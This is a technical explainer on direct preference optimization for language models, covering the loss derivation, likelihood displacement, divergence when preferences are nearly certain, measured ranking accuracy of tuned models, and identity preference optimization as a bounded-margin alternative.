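# Overfitting and likelihood displacement in direct preference optimization

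## What does direct preference optimization train a model to do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labeled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as or better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

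The method spread quickly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it. It is still used in the open model family *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers run a DPO stage and then start reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

For each pair, DPO's loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability has changed from its starting value relative to the dispreferred response's. The failures researchers have since found in DPO come largely from what this comparison does not measure.

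### Responses, pairs and the starting model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

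Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before position $k$, and $\pi$ the model, often called the policy in this literature. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. The natural logs of the token probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which sum to −4.61. Every further token adds a negative term, so a long response has a very low log-probability even when each token is highly likely. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response loses probability, others must gain it.

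A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The label records which response won, but not by how much. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, distinguish on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the model being trained, from off-policy pairs, which come from a static dataset. Current practice includes both. The *Ministral 3* (2026) developers sample two responses from the current model for each example and rank them with a reward model. Olmo 3's data, by contrast, includes 125,000 pairs with the preferred response from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred response from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

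Training on pairs usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an order *WildTrace* (2026) describes as typical of current recipes. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. SFT raises the log-probability of good example responses, token by token, which teaches the model the format and style of an answer so that its samples are worth comparing.

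SFT also supplies the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model that DPO starts from. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model that matched their data, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, to bring the reference closer to the source of the data. This makes the preferred responses fairly likely before DPO begins. Because the reference model never changes, trainers can compute its log-probabilities once, before the first update, and then drop it from memory, as the experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) do.

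### From a reward to a loss

DPO's derivation starts from the two parts of RLHF. One is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how labels arise. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the sigmoid of the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. RLHF fits a reward model by maximizing the probability of the recorded labels under this formula.

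The other part is the objective that the language model then maximizes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the trained model, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. This penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because the trained model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Since the average is over the trained model's own samples, any response that gains much probability affects the penalty.

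The first step of the derivation finds the model that maximizes this objective. Dividing by −β turns the problem, for one prompt, into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

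The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimize can then be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds against the other grow by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1, but only 1.2 at β = 1.

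This formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains expresses the chance of a preference through the optimal model and the reference model, with no reward model in sight. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

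$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The term $s_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response: β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, later showed that the same loss follows from a token-by-token treatment, in which the implicit reward is a sum of one log-ratio per token. The difference between the two log-ratios, before the multiplication by β, is the margin:

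$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss on one pair is then simply $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

The two responses in a pair often differ greatly in length (in Olmo 3's unfiltered GPT-judged data, the 80th percentile of the difference was 538 tokens), and raw log-probabilities would mostly reflect that difference. Log-ratios to the reference model avoid this at the start of training because they begin at zero for responses of any length. Some trainers also divide each log-ratio by the length of its response. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* uses this variant with β = 5 for an OLMo 2 model. For a 100-token response, this is equivalent to multiplying the summed log-ratio by 0.05, so the β of a length-normalized run is not comparable with the default of 0.1 in the original DPO paper.

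The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward is the best possible fit to them, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) restate in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The original proof also needs a reference model that gives every response some probability. The result describes the end point of training when preferences are known across the whole space of responses, not what happens on the way there or with a finite dataset. The DPO loss also no longer contains the KL penalty. In RLHF, β multiplies a penalty that covers everything the model might write, whereas in the DPO loss it multiplies the margin between two particular texts.

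### Two pushes and a weight

Training changes the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each pair pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. The same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, scales both pushes. Within it, $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. This probability is one half at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model are identical. It approaches one as the implicit reward of the dispreferred response rises further above that of the preferred response, and approaches zero as it falls further below.

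Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without this weight. Their "unlikelihood" baseline raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, regardless of how well the model already separates them. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the trained model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They attributed this to lowering the dispreferred response's log-probability without constraint. DPO's weight reduces that downward push on pairs the model already orders correctly, but it never reaches zero.

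The push to raise the preferred response's log-probability and the push to lower the dispreferred response's also act on the same parameters. When the two responses are similar, the second push can outweigh the first and make the preferred response less likely. Even then, a small enough step on a single pair widens the gap between the two log-probabilities.

### One pair with numbers

In an example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred response −38, so it slightly favors the dispreferred response. Training moves these values to −37 and −45. The preferred response has gained 3 and the dispreferred response has lost 7, so the margin is 3 − (−7) = 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, the sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, down from log 2 = 0.693 before training. The weight in the gradient has fallen from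 0.5 to 0.269.

Now subtract 5 from both trained log-probabilities.

| | Preferred log-prob. | Dispreferred log-prob. | Preferred log-ratio | Dispreferred log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained model | −37 | −45 | +3 | −7 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Trained model, both minus 5 | −42 | −50 | −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.313 |

The margin is still 10 and the loss is still 0.313, but the preferred response is about 20 times as likely as under the reference model in the middle row and about one-seventh as likely in the bottom row. The weight in the gradient is also the same, so further training on this pair does no more to raise the preferred response's probability in the bottom row than in the middle row. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published shows why. For each model, it first subtracts the dispreferred log-probability from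 the preferred one, then it computes the loss from the two differences, so any amount added to both log-probabilities cancels before the loss is computed.

A model can have a low loss and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. If the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability 20 lower than that of the rejected response, a margin of 10 would still leave it 10 lower, with the same loss of 0.313.

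### What the loss leaves open

This kind of loss permits three failures, one of which is that the margin can grow without limit. At β = 0.1, a margin of 50 gives a loss of 0.007 and a margin of 100 gives 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Azar and colleagues argue that this makes β ineffective when one response is always preferred.

The preferred response can also become less likely while training appears to succeed. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and note that lowering the loss requires only a larger gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. This happens in practice, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

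The third failure is a shift in probability to text that appears in neither response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if the combined probability of the pair falls, the lost probability goes to out-of-distribution responses, meaning responses unlike those in the preference data. Standard DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so it never scores such text. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) add in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that preference datasets cover only a minuscule part of the possible prompts and responses. Many different models can therefore reach the same minimal loss, including some that put substantial probability on responses no rater compared.

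## Why does DPO diverge when preferences are nearly certain?

When one response in a pair always wins, no value of β limits the margin, a failure that Azar and colleagues trace to the Bradley-Terry model. Turning its formula round gives the reward gap that a preference rate $p$ requires:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of the preference. A rate of 80% requires a gap of log 4 = 1.39, and a rate of 99% requires 4.6. At 100% the denominator is zero, and no finite gap is large enough. With an infinite gap, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal model gives the losing response zero probability however large β is, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

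The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it stays finite while the reward gap is infinite. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses. Moving all of it to the winner gives a KL divergence of log 2, so even at β = 10 the penalty is only 6.9.

### How fast the gap grows

The numbers become extreme well before 100%. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the odds between two responses under a model that minimizes the DPO loss perfectly, given the true preference rate $p$:

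$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An 80% preference multiplies the reference model's odds by 4 at β = 1, and by $4^{10}$, about a million, at the common setting of β = 0.1.

| Preference rate | Reward gap | Margin at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by (β = 1) | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) |
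|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 4 | 1 million |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 99 | $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 69.1 | 999 | $10^{30}$ |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

These factors are less extreme than they look because they apply to whole responses. A margin of 46 spread evenly over 200 tokens is 0.23 per token, which changes the relative odds at each step by about 26%. RLHF has the same optimum, so a large finite factor is a consequence of the chosen β. β stops mattering only in the bottom row.

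The rows just above it show another effect that Azar and colleagues object to. Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward gap, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF both maximize a response's average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty, so the two increases count equally. Whether that is a fault depends on what the trainer wants. Someone who cares about how often raters prefer the model's answers would value the 41-point increase far more than the 0.9-point one.

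### One label per pair

Human raters are seldom unanimous about a pair of answers, but DPO trains on recorded labels, and a few labels can easily agree by chance. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference rate of 80% that appears as 100% in a small sample. At that rate, five independent raters all agree 33% of the time, and three all agree 52% of the time. With one rater, the observed preference is always unanimous, and one time in five it favors the answer that most people like less. The ideal minimizer of the DPO loss then gives zero probability to the better answer.

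Most preference pairs have only one label. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater or release only the aggregated choice. They add that one person's recorded preference is not evidence of a certain preference, and that the remedy is to collect more labels and estimate the preference better. This is statistically correct, but the DPO loss is the same whether the single label reflects a nearly certain preference or an uncertain one.

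Repeated labels would help because the dissenting ones push back. If ten people rate the same pair and eight agree, the average loss is

$$-0.8 \log \sigma(\beta h) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

The second term grows with the margin $h$. The two terms balance where $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, a margin of 13.9 at β = 0.1. With a single label there is no second term, so a larger margin always lowers the loss.

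*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) extends the point from one pair to a finite dataset, in a setting where each response has its own free parameter. There, whatever the value of β, a model minimizes the DPO loss exactly when it gives the dispreferred responses zero probability and every preferred response some probability, however small.

More labels would not help where the preference really is certain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this argument about mathematics, where one solution is correct and the other is wrong, so no sensible rater would reverse the label. Correct and incorrect solutions also share many tokens, and the paper argues that pushing the wrong one's probability towards zero can damage the model's overall performance. Relabeling would not change pairs that developers build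 by rule either. Some Olmo 3 pairs, for example, set a large model's answer against a small model's, and the label depends only on which model wrote which answer.

### Does a separate reward model protect RLHF?

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids infinite reward gaps in practice because its reward model is underfitted, even though it is trained on the same labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Regularization keeps the rewards moderate even where the best fit to the labels would be infinite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves during reinforcement learning. A reward gap of 3, for example, changes the optimal odds between two responses by a factor of about 20 at β = 1. DPO has no separate reward model, so on this account it loses this protection.

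*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the explanation, but six of its authors also belong to Azar's group, so it is hardly independent support. Azar and colleagues compared DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO), their proposed replacement, on toy problems with a few possible responses. They did not train a reward model to test the explanation.

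Their own appendix limits how far the explanation applies. For any reward function, the reward model's loss equals the DPO loss of the language model that is optimal for that reward. RLHF and DPO therefore end at the same model whenever a best-fitting reward exists, even if real preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. The proof excludes cases where the loss keeps falling as rewards go to infinity, as it does for pairs with only one label. A reward model trained on such pairs without stopping early would diverge just as DPO does. Any protection has to come from early stopping or from limits on what the reward model can fit, which two-stage training does not automatically provide.

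Reward models can overfit too. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) constructs a problem with three options where the third may appear in only one comparison, and the probability of this does not shrink as the dataset grows. When it happens, fully minimizing the training loss makes the expected loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large. With more options, the chance of this rises close to one. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones. Preference data for language models look more like the overfitting case, because there are far more possible responses than labels.

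A better-supported argument for a separate reward model is that it can learn more accurately from limited data. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO perform equally well with unlimited data if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the true optimum. They then study a task with finite data in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model restricted to a few features reduces the error to roughly $k \log d / n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92.

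The advantage in that task comes from a reward model that exploits the simple structure of the true reward. Fitting the labels badly is different and can do harm. Shi and colleagues also find that, with unlimited data and an expressive enough language model, RLHF does no better than DPO if its reward model is too weak to represent the true reward. Azar and colleagues propose that underfitting restrains RLHF on near-certain pairs. It may well do so, but nobody in this exchange has measured how much of RLHF's robustness it explains. People training with DPO can also underfit on purpose, and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the problem.

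### Why a real run stops at a finite margin

The loss reaches its minimum only at an infinite margin, which gradient descent approaches slowly. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 on one pair requires a margin of about 46, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{46}$. At that margin, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. Every further 23 units of margin cut the weight by another factor of ten, so a run with a limited number of steps ends at a finite margin. β still affects the margin needed for a given loss. At β = 1, a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of only 4.6.

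Shared parameters can also limit the margin. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs that each compare a short answer with a long one, with one label per pair, and the short answer wins 80 times. If the network can only adjust a general preference for short answers, all 100 pairs have the same margin in favor of the short one. The 20 contrary labels then limit that margin just as repeated labels on a single pair would, and the best margin is again 13.9 at β = 0.1. If the network can tell the pairs apart and fit each label separately, this limit disappears. Large language models can do some of both, and they fit individual pairs more as training repeats the same data.

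In theory, limiting the rewards would restore β's influence. If no reward gap can exceed $R$, the optimal odds change by at most a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, which shrinks towards one as β grows. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) examines a finite-sample example with a restricted class of reward functions and concludes that DPO needs a large β there to avoid overfitting. However, the large β introduces a high bias. The claim that DPO overfits "at every β" therefore holds for models that can fit any reward gap but needs qualifying for more constrained ones.

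In the most recent theoretical treatment, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm that the best possible predictor of preferences outputs the log-odds, which are infinite when the preference is certain. Their finite-sample theorem covers a version of DPO that clips each response's implicit reward to the range from −B to B. This version cannot diverge because the margin cannot exceed 2B/β. The theorem also assumes that true preference rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they leave deterministic preferences to future work.

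Within those limits the theorem does cover the case of an 80% preference with one label per pair. It bounds how far the expected loss of the trained model lies above the lowest achievable loss, using four terms:

- an approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows
- a penalty for preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model
- a term for the flexibility of the network, which can grow with its size
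- a sampling error, $2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/2n}$, for $n$ pairs and a failure probability of α

With B = 5, 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the sampling error alone is 0.086, compared with a loss of 0.693 before training. The bound on loss also implies a bound on accuracy, which is how often the model raises the preferred response's odds relative to the reference model. With the same numbers, accuracy could be up to 41 percentage points below the best achievable, even before adding the other three terms. So the theorem shows that many singly labeled pairs can together teach a clipped model the right preferences on average, but it does not address how far an ordinary, unclipped DPO run moves from its reference model.

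### What trained models do

Chen and colleagues measured how far real models are from the ideal using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the dispreferred one. A pair can have a positive margin even when the model gives the dispreferred response more probability.

"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" tested open models on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60%, meaning that they gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. To calculate the ideal accuracy, the paper took AlpacaFarm pairs that four people had rated and put the vote shares into the formula for the perfect minimizer of the DPO loss. Unanimous votes gave infinite odds, so the paper added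 0.001 to the losing side's share. The four tuned models in this comparison had a measured accuracy of 40–42%, while the ideal accuracy was 93–99% at the median of the β values tested. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. Adjusting for length raised the measured accuracy to 53–54%, against an ideal of 73–98%.

DPO barely changed how the models ranked these pairs. Zephyr's accuracy without length adjustment rose from 41.5% to 42.1%, and Tülu 2's rose from 41.9% to 42.1%. But many open models lack documented training data, so part of the shortfall could come from pairs the models had not seen in training.

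To rule that out, Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations, using GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three random seeds each. They tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they report in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

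The explanation is the reference model's starting point. If the reference model gives the dispreferred response a log-probability $c$ higher than the preferred one, training corrects the order only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.47 for a deficit $c$ of 5, 0.13 for a deficit of 20, and 0.01 for a deficit of 46. Long responses can easily have deficits of this size, and Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

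These results are good evidence that ordinary runs stop far from the ideal minimizer, because any pair still in the wrong order has a margin smaller than its starting deficit, and therefore finite. The results are weaker evidence that the model has stayed close to its reference, since a pair with a deficit of 50 can have a margin of 45 and still count as wrong.

In the same experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and most of their runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first. Validation loss then rose, and ranking accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only much later. This is the direction Azar and colleagues predict, because the model fits the recorded labels more closely while predicting new ones less well. However, all the training runs used the same dataset, and Llama 2 trained for only one epoch.

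Stopping at the lowest validation loss may still be too late. During the first epoch of Pythia's training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the model's responses to 500 training prompts against the reference model's. At first, the win rate rose along with ranking accuracy. As the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate began to fall, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and validation loss was still falling.

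## How does identity preference optimization bound the margin, and what does that fix?

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the margin of every preference pair a finite target and penalizes margins above the target as well as below it. Azar and colleagues released the method in October 2023 to keep β effective when one response is always preferred. IPO uses the same pairs and frozen reference model as DPO, but replaces DPO's loss on the margin $h$, $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, with the squared distance between $h$ and the target.

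### Two choices of Ψ

DPO and IPO both belong to a family of objectives that Azar and colleagues call Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the comparison responses, $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of this chance. The first term is high when raters often prefer the model's responses to those from $\mu$. Ψ determines how much each extra percentage point of preference adds to that term.

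The logit, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, leads to DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logit of a preference probability is the reward gap, so the first term becomes an average of reward gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))\big] = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[r(y')]$$

The last term is the same for every $y$, so it doesn't affect which model is best. Dropping it leaves the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO. The logit has no upper limit, so a preference with probability 1 overwhelms any KL penalty.

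IPO uses the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, so the reward of a response is its average win rate against $\mu$, written $g(y)$ below. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards can differ by at most 1, and the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. That limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 10. A larger β therefore always holds the model closer to its reference, however one-sided the preferences are. Each percentage point of preference also counts equally. Raising a preference from 50% to 91% counts about 45 times as much as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, whereas under the logit the two increases count the same.

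### From win rates to a squared loss

A trainer could maximize this objective with reinforcement learning, using a model of the win rate as the reward. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, as DPO does. They begin from the same closed form for the best model, with $g(y)$ as the reward. Comparing two responses cancels the normalizing constant and leaves the margin that the optimal model has between them:

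$$h^*(y, y') = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\beta}$$

There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and a single squared loss combines them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h(y,y') - \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has exactly one minimum if $\mu$ and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the logits, the model's unnormalized log-probabilities. It curves upward in every direction except adding the same amount to all the logits, which does not change the model's probabilities.

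The win rates $g$ are unknown, because a dataset records only who won each comparison. The next step replaces the difference in win rates with the label $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if $y'$ won:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h(y,y') - \frac{I(y,y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

This target is different for a particular pair, but over the whole distribution the two losses differ only by a constant. The margin is a difference of two log-ratios, $f(y) - f(y')$ with $f = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, expanding either square gives the same cross-term, $\mathbb{E}[(2g(y) - 1) f(y)]$. This term depends on the preferences only through each response's average result against $\mu$, so the loss can use individual labels in place of that average.

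Each recorded comparison then enters the loss twice, once as a win for $y_w$ with a target of $1/\beta$ and once in reverse order as a loss for $y_l$ with a target of 0. Writing $h$ for the margin between $y_w$ and $y_l$, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The constant at the end does not affect training, which leaves the IPO loss:

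$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target margin is 0.5 at β = 1, 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. Training widens the gap between the two responses when the margin is below the target, with a gradient proportional to the remaining distance, and narrows the gap when the margin is above it.

If several raters label the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose $y_w$, their labels set targets of opposite sign, and the margin that minimizes the loss for that pair is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares this margin with DPO's.

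| Preference rate | DPO margin at β = 0.1 | IPO margin at β = 0.1 | IPO multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 | 148 |

When a single label makes an 80% preference look certain, IPO's target margin is 5 instead of 3. IPO still overstates the preference, and it still moves the margin in the wrong direction when the rater disagrees with most people, but the error is bounded.

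The table also shows that the same β has a different effect in the two methods. IPO's margin is smaller in every row, and IPO would need a β of about 0.02 to match DPO's 13.9 at an 80% preference. Comparing the methods at equal β therefore gives IPO less drift by construction.

In the derivation, the step from win rates to labels requires both responses to come independently from the same distribution. Practical datasets often break this condition, as Olmo 3's does by pairing a large model's answer with a small model's. On such data the IPO loss still pulls every margin towards $1/(2\beta)$, but the proof no longer shows that the resulting model maximizes its win rate minus the KL penalty.

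### Two responses, then three

The simplest test has two responses, a reference model and a $\mu$ that each give them equal probability, and raters who always prefer the first. Half of the first response's comparisons are with itself, which count as a 50% win rate, and half are with the second response, which it always beats. Its overall win rate is therefore 3/4, and the second response's is 1/4. IPO's optimal model gives the first response a probability of

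$$\frac{e^{0.75/\beta}}{e^{0.75/\beta} + e^{0.25/\beta}} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

| β | Winner's probability under IPO | Winner's probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |

At β = 10 the IPO model barely differs from its reference, and at β = 0.1 it almost always gives the winning response.

Azar and colleagues then trained small models by gradient descent on sampled preferences. Each model has no prompt and consists of three logits, one for each possible response. The dataset, D1, has one comparison for each pair: $y_a$ beat $y_b$, $y_b$ beat $y_c$ and $y_a$ beat $y_c$. They trained with Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine comparisons at random for each step, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. With DPO, the model ended up choosing $y_a$ every time, whatever the value of β. With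 IPO, the probabilities stayed spread out when β was large, and the results were similar across the ten seeds.

The IPO loss can be minimized by hand here. With a uniform reference model, the margin at the minimum is $1/(3\beta)$ between adjacent responses in the ordering and $2/(3\beta)$ between $y_a$ and $y_c$. The three responses get probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

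These experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't show whether IPO helps with language models. Azar and colleagues left that test to future work.

### Win rate against KL divergence in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues tested this by comparing DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss is $\max(0, 1 - \beta h)$. For each method, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of β and trained for one epoch after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between settings mean little.

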